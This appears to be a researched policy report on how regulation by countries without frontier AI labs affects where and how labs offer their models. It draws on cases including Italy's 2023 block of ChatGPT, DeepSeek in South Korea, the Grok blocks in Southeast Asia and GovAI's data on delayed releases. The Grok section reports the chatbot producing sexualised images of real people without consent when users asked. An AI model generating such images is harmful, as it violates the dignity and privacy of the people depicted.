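# How AI rules in countries without frontier labs affect where and in what form frontier models are offered

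## What a country without a frontier lab can regulate, and how labs can respond

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. These companies, or labs, sell access across most of the world. A government in Brasília, Seoul or Brussels therefore has to deal with a technology that its citizens, firms and ministries use daily but that no company on its territory makes. It has no say over how the models are trained, but it can set conditions within its own territory. Each lab then has to decide whether to meet those conditions and, if so, whether to change its product only for users in that country or for everyone.

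Before chatbots existed, lawyers and economists had studied how companies respond to rules on chemicals, cars and online privacy. They found that when one large market adopts a strict rule, companies sometimes follow it everywhere, and sometimes sell a local version of the product or stop selling it in that market.

### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a "middle power" is, and have variously defined it by military strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or how a state describes itself. For AI, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) defines it more narrowly as a country that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rules affect how companies deploy models. It counts a country as hosting a frontier developer if a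 company headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. As of July 2026, France and Canada count as middle powers, even though Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models there.

The definition depends on whether a country hosts a frontier lab because a model acquires its abilities during development. In Schwab and colleagues' example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, and the images can then appear wherever people use it. A government with a lab in its jurisdiction can step in while the developer is making those choices, whereas other governments encounter the model only once it is finished. Defining the group by wealth instead would work poorly, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on model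 providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

Other writers define middle powers differently. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, means advanced economies without a strong position of their own in AI, roughly the G20 minus the United States and China, which would exclude Kenya, Nigeria and Chile. Sources also disagree about the European Union. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts Europe among the middle powers. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank report that Amazon and Microsoft supported, separates the EU from a group that includes the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore. The EU is a middle power under the hosting test, but it has a far larger market than the others and a binding law aimed at model developers. A lab's concessions to the EU are therefore weak evidence that it would make similar ones to Chile.

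### Where a rule can attach

A country without a frontier lab can still regulate several stages of a model's life cycle. Its regulatory tools differ by stage, and so does how easily a lab can move the activity elsewhere.

| Where the rule attaches | What a government can require | Main levers | Can the lab move the activity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Permission for copyrighted works, a legal basis for personal data | Fines, damages in court | Yes, by training abroad |
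| Placing on the market | Testing, documentation, a local representative who answers to the regulator | Fines, a ban on sale | No, the customers stay |
| Use | Limits on AI in hiring, lending or public services | Penalties for local firms, licence conditions, procurement terms | No |
| Storage of data | Keeping records inside the territory | Fines, bans on transfer, procurement terms | Only by giving up the customers |
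| Place of computation | Running the model on local processors | Data-centre licences, procurement terms | Yes, unless the rule covers local customers |

Training is the easiest stage to move. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a firm could process copyrighted works outside the EU, exploiting doubt about how far European copyright law extends, and then sell the resulting model to Europeans. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, anticipates some of this. Recital 22 extends the law to providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) in other countries when they intend their systems' output to be used in the Union. This ties the duty to European users, whose location a firm can change much less easily than that of its computing clusters.

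A market's rules also affect companies that the law does not cover. In its study of four African countries, *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) distinguishes legal applicability from three other kinds of exposure: a European client may write the Act's requirements into a contract, compliance may become a practical condition of winning European business, and investors or customers may worry about a firm's reputation. A contract clause does not subject a supplier to the whole Act, but for a small supplier the commercial pressure can matter more than whether the Act legally applies.

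Rules on use are the most common kind. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, binding duties mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that are already supervised, such as banks. A regulator that licenses banks can set terms for the AI they buy without contacting the lab. A ministry can do the same through its own AI contracts, and Brookings proposes that middle powers pool such purchases to give suppliers a market worth adapting to. However, a bank can refuse to use a model or restrict its use, but it cannot change what the lab trained the model to do.

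### The responses open to a lab

A lab that dislikes a rule has six broad options. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes or gives examples of all six, mostly from other industries.

The lab can comply everywhere, as Google and Facebook did when they applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide. It can make a regional variant, with weights, filters, features or instructions that differ by country. Tesla did the equivalent when it reduced its Autopilot functions in Europe through a software update and left cars elsewhere unchanged. The lab can also delay, launching first where rules are lighter and taking on the cost of compliance later. Or it can withhold the product from that market for good, usually by disabling the service for users in that country (geoblocking).

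A lab can also relocate the regulated activity to a place with lighter rules while keeping the product on sale, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. Siegmann and Anderljung think manufacturers could in principle move factories to escape requirements for AI in machinery, though the expense would usually deter them. Finally, the lab can ignore the rule. If nobody enforces it, firms may not comply even where it was passed, and then it has no influence abroad either.

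### When a local rule becomes a worldwide one

*The Brussels Effect* (2012), an article by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, gave the spread of EU standards its name. A de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies choose to apply the EU's rule worldwide. A de jure effect occurs when other governments copy the rule into their own law, often because companies that already comply lobby for it so that their domestic rivals bear the same burden. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the article, restates the conditions for the de facto effect.

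The regulator needs a large market that exporters are unwilling to lose. American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in the EU, barely reacted to its rules on recyclable parts, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which sold many there, adjusted. The regulator also needs regulatory capacity, meaning expert staff and, above all, the authority to shut non-compliant firms out of the market. It must prefer strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard will usually satisfy the laxer ones. And it must regulate targets that cannot move. Consumers will not leave Europe because a rule makes toys more expensive, but a tax on trading drives capital elsewhere.

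These four conditions give a government power only over what foreign companies do in its own market. The worldwide effect depends on the fifth, non-divisibility, which means that the company gains more from a single standard than from exploiting laxer rules elsewhere. The reason can be legal, as with a global merger, which the parties cannot complete one country at a time; technical, when engineers cannot easily separate a service by market; or economic, when scale makes one production line cheaper than two. Bradford (2021), interviewed in *The European Union in a globalised world*, added reputation, because some firms do not want to tell customers elsewhere that they get less protection than Europeans. She also thought that only the EU met all five conditions.

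The conditions closely match the table above. A lab can move its training runs to another country but can't move its users, so a government has much more power over the sale of a model than over how a lab assembles its data. Its power over computation falls between the two. A lab can serve Indonesian customers from Singapore until Indonesia requires local processing, after which it must build there or leave.

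Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in August 2022, working from the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. They split a company's choice into two steps, whether to stay in the EU and then whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere, and revised Bradford's list to match. Market size became "favourable market properties", which include how far a few multinational firms dominate, because they can more easily settle on the same compliance strategy. Immobility became a question of demand, meaning whether Europeans will keep buying the product after it changes and whether buyers elsewhere will accept the European version, and divisibility became a comparison of costs.

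They put the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15%, while other estimates are 20% and 22%. Their central idea about cost is the fork, the point in development at which the compliant and non-compliant versions diverge. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot is a late fork, which a company can add for European addresses at almost no expense. A requirement about the data behind a model may force an early fork, with a second training run and a second product to maintain. They expected EU rules to have a worldwide effect on medical devices, where repeating safety studies is costly, and perhaps on software that manages workers. They left the question open for general-purpose models. A lab can keep the European version separate cheaply if fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or filtering its outputs is enough to comply.

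These forecasts predate ChatGPT and relied on a draft of the EU rules that included no duties for general-purpose models. The categories have held up better than the specific predictions. Scholars still disagree about whether labs can comply in the EU market alone with the EU's final rules for models.

### A decision rule

Let R be the profit a lab expects from a market before compliance costs, V the cost of serving that market with a variant, and G the cost of applying the rule worldwide. In the two-step choice, the lab picks the option with the highest expected profit: R − V for a variant, R − G for a global standard, or zero for withholding.

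A lab pays C, the cost of creating a compliant version, whether it offers that version as a variant or as its global standard. A variant adds D, the cost of maintaining two versions and working out which users should get which. A global standard avoids D but adds L, the lost sales and extra running costs elsewhere from giving everyone the compliant version. The total cost is V = C + D for a variant and G = C + L for a global standard, so the choice between them depends only on whether D is larger than L. C matters for whether the lab stays, so a government that makes its rule more expensive without changing D or L brings the lab closer to leaving and does nothing to turn the rule into a world standard.

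The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. In the first case, a government requires a filter on certain political topics, which is easy to add in that country alone and would be unpopular elsewhere. In the second, it requires a change in how the lab trains the model. Training two versions is expensive, and customers elsewhere would hardly notice the change.

| Invented figures | Local content filter | Change to training |
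| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit from the market, R | 400 | 400 |
| Compliance cost, C | 20 | 60 |
| Duplication cost, D | 10 | 300 |
| Loss elsewhere, L | 150 | 40 |
| V = C + D | 30 | 360 |
| G = C + L | 170 | 100 |
| R − V | **370** | 40 |
| R − G | 230 | **300** |
| Result | Variant | Global standard |

Suppose a smaller country, where R is 80, adopts the training rule. The lab would lose 280 by building a variant and 20 by adopting a global standard, so it withholds the model. If five such countries adopt the same rule, their combined R is again 400 and the lab changes its model for everyone. If each writes a slightly different rule, the lab may face five separate compliance costs, which would shrink or eliminate the advantage of acting together.

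The same terms, with small additions, describe the other three responses. A lab that delays has a payoff of zero for now and expects V or G to fall as its engineers do the work or the regulator clarifies the rule. A lab that relocates keeps R and avoids most of the cost. Ignoring the rule is worth R − pS, where p is the chance of a penalty and S is its size. S can exceed everything the lab earns in the country. For example, the draft that Siegmann and Anderljung studied allowed fines of up to 30 million euros or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. But even a large S is a weak deterrent if p is close to zero.

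### How much leverage middle powers have

Much of the disagreement about middle-power regulation is about whether anyone will enforce the rules. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay of January 2026, accepts that conditions on market entry can in effect govern development when a lab cannot build a separate product for a vital market. But he doubts that anyone will enforce them once they become too burdensome, because a frontier developer can enlist the US administration and European governments fear retaliation. He also thinks the approach is becoming less effective. It worked for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because mid-level officials could build up compliance routines before politicians paid attention. AI and the regulation of American technology companies are now both prominent political issues, so opposition forms earlier. He also thinks the transparency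 Europe gained from the AI Act may be little more than California's law would have brought anyway.

Leicht wants safety advocates in these countries to work on deployment instead, for instance on defences against criminals who use AI. In February 2026 he argued that middle powers cannot build frontier models and should offer computing capacity in return for guaranteed access. But in an interview with Reed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he proposed that allied democracies build their own models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. Under either plan, a country's bargaining power comes from assets that others need, and regulation contributes little.

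Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, reach a more hopeful view by starting from the firms that use the models. They call most of the world "deployer states", home to businesses that adapt other companies' models to particular jobs. This takes no more resources than ordinary software development, so they expect many competing deployers, few of them very large. A regulator can penalise a local deployer without help from abroad. Deployers who follow the rules have reason to report competitors who break them. Deployers also want rules for the labs that supply them, because they would rather buy well-tested models and share the liability.

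The three authors concede that some risks lie beyond the deployer's control, and that few states acting alone can enforce their laws against a foreign lab. They propose that countries act in coalition. In many bodies that write technical standards, each national member has one vote, and under the AI Act a company that follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law. Countries that could not pressure a lab individually can therefore help write the standards it is judged by. In terms of the decision rule, acting together raises R, and agreeing on one text holds down C.

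The two camps agree that governments have power over deployment, but disagree about whether that power extends back to the lab. Leicht's strongest point is a forecast that Washington would intervene in a confrontation. On the other side, Brookings observes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave, although it also calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The deployer-state argument is weakened by its assumption that a local business stands between the lab and the public. When a lab offers a chatbot directly to consumers from abroad, the lab is the deployer. The regulator then has no domestic firm to fine, and has to be willing to block a service that its own citizens use.

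## Blocked services: ChatGPT in Italy, DeepSeek in South Korea, Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Several governments have blocked chatbots that their citizens were already using. Italy acted against OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023 and against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. South Korea suspended downloads of DeepSeek's app about two weeks later. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut off Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is also built into his social network, X. ChatGPT, Grok and the Korean release of DeepSeek's app all came back within eleven weeks, after the companies accepted conditions. Because people used these services before and after the block, outsiders can see what changed, which is rarely possible when a company delays a launch.

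### How a block works

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on its maker's servers, and users reach it through an app or a web page. The company, an app store or an internet provider can each restrict access.

The company can geoblock its service. Every device on the internet connects from a numerical address, and commercial databases match most addresses to a country, so OpenAI can refuse requests from Italian addresses. This covers both the app and the website, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

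Apple and Google run a separate app store for each country and can remove an app from just one of them. Removal prevents new downloads in that country, but installed copies and the website keep working.

Internet providers can block a service without the company's consent. A regulator typically has them alter the domain name system, the directory that translates a site's name into a network address, so that the name no longer leads anywhere. Providers can also drop traffic to the address itself. Grok has its own app and website but also answers inside X. With either method, blocking only Grok's own addresses leaves the version inside X running, and providers can't remove that version without blocking X.

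Users get round these blocks with virtual private networks, which route traffic through a server in another country. If a block relies on the domain name system (DNS), switching to a foreign DNS service can also undo it. IBTimes UK's *Malaysia Bans Grok* described Malaysians sharing both methods almost as soon as the January 2026 restriction began. The company still loses many casual users, who won't take the trouble.

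Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, limit all of these methods, because a government can block a service but cannot recall copies of a model. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so Italy and South Korea could act only against its app and website. This matters little to a privacy regulator, since a copy running on a Korean firm's own server sends nothing to China. It matters much more to a regulator that objects to what a model produces, since no company can turn on a country-specific filter for an image generator that someone runs at home.

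### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to the Italian news agency AGI (*"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT*, 2023). Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. The Garante acted under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data.

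The Garante addressed the order to OpenAI, not to internet providers. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI could comply only by blocking users in Italy. It blocked them itself, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and told the Garante that it wanted to cooperate. The two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven.

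| Condition | Whom it covered | Deadline (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Publish a notice explaining how training uses personal data | Everyone whose data OpenAI had used | 30 April |
| 2. Offer a tool for objecting to that use | At least people connecting from Italy | 30 April |
| 3. Offer a tool for correcting false personal data, or erasing it if correction is impossible | At least people connecting from Italy | 30 April |
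| 4. Show the notice at sign-up or first login | Users connecting from Italy | 30 April |
| 5. Stop citing the user contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" | No geographical limit | 30 April |
| 6. Let users refuse training on their own chats, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest | At least users connecting from Italy | 30 April |
| 7. Ask for users' ages and turn away minors | Users connecting from Italy | 30 April |
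| 8. Plan a system to verify ages | No geographical limit | Plan by 31 May, start by 30 September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media | The Italian public | 15 May |

The words "at least" in three of the conditions set a minimum, and OpenAI went beyond it. When ChatGPT returned on 28 April, OpenAI offered citizens across the EU a new form for refusing the use of their personal data in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. The EU was probably the natural limit, since the GDPR applies in every member state and any other member state's authority could have issued the same order. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain its model. The changes were notices, forms and an age question, all of which a company can add to a finished product.

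Within seventeen days, OpenAI satisfied the Garante's conditions for reopening ChatGPT. The media campaign was due after the service returned, and the Garante later concluded that OpenAI had never run it. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros for this and four other violations: failing to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante, having no proven legal basis for training, having an inadequate privacy policy and lacking age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign.

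The civil court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026 on the ground that the wrong authority had imposed it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European base in one member state answers to that state's regulator for processing that affects several countries. The Garante opened its penalty case on 26 January 2024, twenty days before the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that OpenAI had completed before that recognition. The judge found no legal basis for treating completed infringements differently and held that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland.

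The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the legal scholars Christakis and Monga stressed in an analysis reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The decision against OpenAI had been the only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

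The judgment shows that a lab can choose which European authority supervises it by choosing where to open an office, a form of regulatory arbitrage that doesn't involve moving any users or servers. OpenAI did not do this to escape the Italian order, since by its own account it had set up the Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante acted. But because of the Irish company, Italy could not repeat its 2023 action in the same way today. Article 66 of the GDPR still allows urgent national measures, but only for up to three months.

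### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot gained millions of users around the world in January 2025. On 30 January, the Garante used the same power to limit the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the service (Garante, 2026). The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. OpenAI had asked for a meeting within days, but the Garante had no one to negotiate with in DeepSeek's case and could only forbid the processing.

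In South Korea, DeepSeek had about 1.2 million smartphone users in the fourth week of January, second only to ChatGPT, according to an estimate in Value The Markets' *Downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps paused in South Korea over privacy concerns*, a reprint of an Associated Press story. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the country's privacy act, began a review that month. It found that DeepSeek was not open about passing data to third parties and might be collecting too much. DeepSeek appointed a local representative. On the evening of 15 February, Apple and Google removed its apps from their Korean stores. PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) describes this as a pause by the company while it worked with the regulator.

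South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek app downloads was much milder than Italy's action against ChatGPT. The website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). People who already had the app could keep using it, and the commission only advised them not to enter personal information, according to Asia Business Daily.

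On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' personal information to companies in China and the United States without consent when it launched in Korea, and had also transferred their prompts (Reuters, in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*, 2025). Downloads resumed four days later, after DeepSeek had rewritten its privacy policy, published it in Korean and stated in it that it follows the Korean act. Users could now refuse transfers to companies in China and the United States (The Annapurna Express, *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*). Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* calls this a partial acceptance of the commission's recommendations.

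These changes were specific to Korea and dealt with consent and disclosure. Fortune's *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores* (2025) reported that several countries had questioned DeepSeek's practice of keeping user data on servers in China, a concern that an opt-out form does not remove. Australia and Taiwan responded by barring DeepSeek from government devices and systems, and several South Korean ministries blocked it on their own computers. A government can do this without a new law or the lab's agreement because it is acting as an employer. But such a ban gives the lab little reason to change its product, since the public can still use it.

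### Grok in Southeast Asia and the United Kingdom

At the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The sample shows how little Grok's filters were stopping, but it comes from the week when the practice was spreading, so it doesn't measure normal use.

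Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X on 3 January 2026 and to xAI on 8 January (Yusof, 2026, *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*). Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights in a statement quoted by Marketing-Interactive. The ministry's authority comes from a rule that online services, which must register as electronic system providers, keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia followed on 11 January. The MCMC cited repeated misuse of Grok to produce obscene and non-consensual images, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). It also objected that X's safeguards relied mainly on users reporting images after the fact.

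X changed the product in stages. It first restricted image editing for free users, but only when they asked in public replies to Grok. TechSpot found that the same function was available on the desktop site and by long-pressing an image in the app. On 14 January the company announced two further measures. It stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing for all users, including paying ones, and the version of the statement in FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* includes the word "globally". It also geoblocked the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. These jurisdictions included the United Kingdom. The limits still did not cover Grok's built-in assistant, according to a Politico report summarised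 in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

Both governments then lifted their blocks. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives and once the company had confirmed that the safeguards were in place, according to the regulator's statement in Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February, after receiving a letter in which X listed stronger technical protection, restricted access to some features, stricter internal rules and procedures for handling incidents. The ministry said it would test these measures continuously and might block Grok again, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*.

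The United Kingdom left Grok online and opened an investigation of X on 12 January under its Online Safety Act 2023. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It cannot order a block itself, but in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers cut off a site, or make advertisers and payment firms withdraw from it. Ofcom's progress page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), listed the case as still open on 14 October. By then X had fixed a flaw that let unverified accounts reach age-restricted pornography, and Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content. Indonesia and Malaysia took days to block Grok, while the British investigation had produced no finding after nine months. However, X had to give Ofcom far more information than it would probably have given in one meeting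 or a letter.

### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

The European Commission also opened an investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that the law applies to platforms and search engines, so it covers Grok inside X but not a stand-alone app whose only purpose is to undress people. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban in the AI Act instead, and on 7 May the Parliament and the member states agreed on one, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

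The new text forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the wording and the maximum fine, which is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Besides apps built to make such images, the ban covers systems that companies place on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026), so it extends to general image generators such as Grok's.

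How much a lab must change depends on what counts as reasonable. Euronews (2026) understood the May agreement to mean that developers of large models must build permanent blocks into their core software. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. A company can add these around a model for European users alone, much as X did in January. On that reading, a lab could comply with a regional variant rather than a worldwide standard.

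On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still open to Europeans. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported this count, which Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned. The ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. A check on the first afternoon is little evidence of how the ban will eventually work, but it is informative that the one site that had disappeared was subject to Estonian law. For the others, the Commission has turned to companies it can reach, sending Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information on how they prevent the spread of such tools.

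### Market size and the concessions

Market size does not seem to be the main source of a country's leverage. Malaysia's economy is less than a fifth the size of Italy's, yet its block of Grok lasted less than half as long as Italy's block of ChatGPT.

| Blocked service | Dates | What the company conceded | Where the change applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 March to 28 April 2023 | Notices, objection and correction tools, age question | Partly Italy, partly the whole EU |
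| DeepSeek, South Korea | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Korean privacy policy, right to refuse transfers | South Korea |
| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | Written promise to obey local law, safeguards open to testing | Editing limit worldwide, generation limit by country |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 to 23 January 2026 | Confirmation of safeguards | As for Indonesia |
| Grok, Philippines | 16 to 21 January 2026 | Promise to remove image manipulation and pornography | The Philippines |

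RSIS (2026), a policy institute in Singapore, saw the Grok blocks as the moment when Southeast Asian states went from late adopters to early movers in AI regulation. The blocks were certainly early, but it is much less clear whether they caused X's worldwide limit on editing. X announced the limit four days after Indonesia's block, but also two days after Ofcom opened a case that could cost X a tenth of its worldwide revenue, and amid public anger in many countries.

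The Philippines offers a cleaner test, because its block began two days after X's announcement. *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* (Mitra, 2026) reports that the telecoms regulator cut off the app within 24 hours of a request from the government's cybercrime centre. Less than a week later, xAI agreed to remove the offending features for the local market, according to *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (The Sun Daily, 2026). So a country with a modest market can win a further change after a worldwide one. The change may have been small, though, because the main evidence for xAI's promise is the centre's own account, and xAI may simply have added the Philippines to the places where its geoblock already applied.

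The decision rule from the previous section explains most of this. In all five cases the cost of a local variant, V, was small. Nobody asked for a new model, and X could already switch features off by country. Even a small profit from the market, R, is enough to justify a concession that costs little, so the blocks are weak evidence about whether Malaysia could win an expensive one, such as a change to training.

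The rule may also explain why X treated its two image functions differently. Grok's edits of strangers' photographs were public, and keeping the function anywhere was damaging X's reputation, so L, the loss from removing it worldwide, was low or even negative. Generating new images of people in swimwear caused less outrage and presumably had paying customers, so X removed that function only where the law required it. This is an inference from the outcome, since X has not published its reasons.

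The behavior of nudification sites is hard to explain by market size. The EU accounts for about a sixth of visits to the leading sites, probably a larger share than Malaysia's share of Grok's visits, yet most of the sites ignored the EU's ban on its first day. Regulators can reach X through its offices, advertisers, app-store listings and famous owner. An anonymous site risks little by staying online until an internet provider, payment firm or search engine cuts it off. Its operator can also use an open-weight image model, which leaves the Commission with no lab to negotiate with.

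## Delayed and withheld releases in the EU and the UK, 2018 to May 2026

A lab that expects trouble with a regulator can launch late in that market or skip it, to avoid a dispute like the one OpenAI had with Italy in 2023. Regulators do not announce these delays, and the company's own explanation is often the only one. The broadest evidence is a comparison by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) of when models reached the EU, the UK and the United States over eight years.

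### Counting late and missing models

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026, covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers recorded whether each model was released in the EU and the UK later than in the US, or not at all. They then used public sources to judge the most likely primary cause of each delay or non-release, though other causes may have contributed.

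| | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in reaching the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The percentages work out to about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK, which together are close to the dataset's total of 68, so GovAI seems to have counted a model that reached both places late as two cases. It attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The study's summary gives no cause for the remaining three, possibly because the public record was unclear. Each of the 375 releases could have been delayed in either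 jurisdiction or both, so regulation was the main cause of a delay in about 7% of 750 possible cases.

Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available, according to GovAI's analysis using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The UK never had to wait for the model at the top of the index. The EU waited 71 days in 2024 for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could use the model through its API, the interface for building applications, as soon as Americans could. This is probably because a business that builds on an API usually decides which personal data to process and is responsible for it, whereas the lab has that role in its own app.

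GovAI calls its attributions tentative, and the report received extensive feedback but no formal peer review. A larger problem is that public information about a delay often comes from the company, which has reason to blame a regulator rather than its own engineers. Some of the 56 cases attributed to regulation may therefore have had other causes. The count also gives minor research models the same weight as flagships, and releases delayed by a few weeks the same weight as those that never happened.

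Many European complaints concern features, which a count of model releases can miss. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, ran the same Google search in Brussels and Washington and got an AI-written summary only in Washington. Google launched these summaries, called AI Overviews, in the United States in May 2024. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reports that they reached the EU nine months later and that only eight member states had them by April 2025. Meta sold its Ray-Ban smart glasses in Europe without the AI functions.

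Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI offers two explanations. Labs that began as research groups became commercial companies, with staff to handle compliance and more reason to sell everywhere. Regulators also clarified how data protection law applies to language models. Both changes happened over the same years, so it is unclear from the data how much each contributed. There were no delays in early 2026 among models that labs released to the public, but several of the most capable models went only to vetted organisations, a practice called trusted access. GovAI thinks US national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

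### Why data protection law was the main barrier

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. Figueiredo (2026) also stressed the contrast between the AI Act and the GDPR in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. Timing explains much of the difference. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so they cover only the last ten months of the dataset, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the UK kept nearly the same law after leaving the EU.

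Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. A lab that trains on web pages and social media posts processes personal data, because people write about themselves and each other. It cannot ask everyone mentioned in billions of documents for consent, so labs usually rely on "legitimate interests". To use this basis, a company must need the data to pursue a genuine interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. Those people can also object to the processing, which is why so many of the disputes have been about objection forms.

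The company weighs these interests itself and finds out later whether the regulator agrees. The law sets no numerical threshold or test that would settle the matter beforehand, and a fine can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. A lab may accept this risk for a product it has already launched in Europe but not for one it has yet to launch there.

The GDPR's protection of sensitive information is even harder to satisfy. Article 9 prohibits processing data about matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation unless one of a short list of conditions applies. Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that none of these conditions neatly fits model training. Yet a lab that collects data on the necessary scale is likely to pick up some sensitive data. In draft guidelines issued in 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, proposed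 a partial solution. Incidental collection may fall outside the ban if the processing resembles a search engine's work, the lab neither intended to collect the data nor could easily have known in advance that it would, and it takes steps to prevent the data from spreading. Regulators would judge this case by case.

Regulators also had to decide whether a finished model contains personal data. If it does, the lab processes personal data each time it offers the model, and a breach of data protection law during training can affect whether the lab may lawfully offer it. The British regulator published its position on this only in October 2026.

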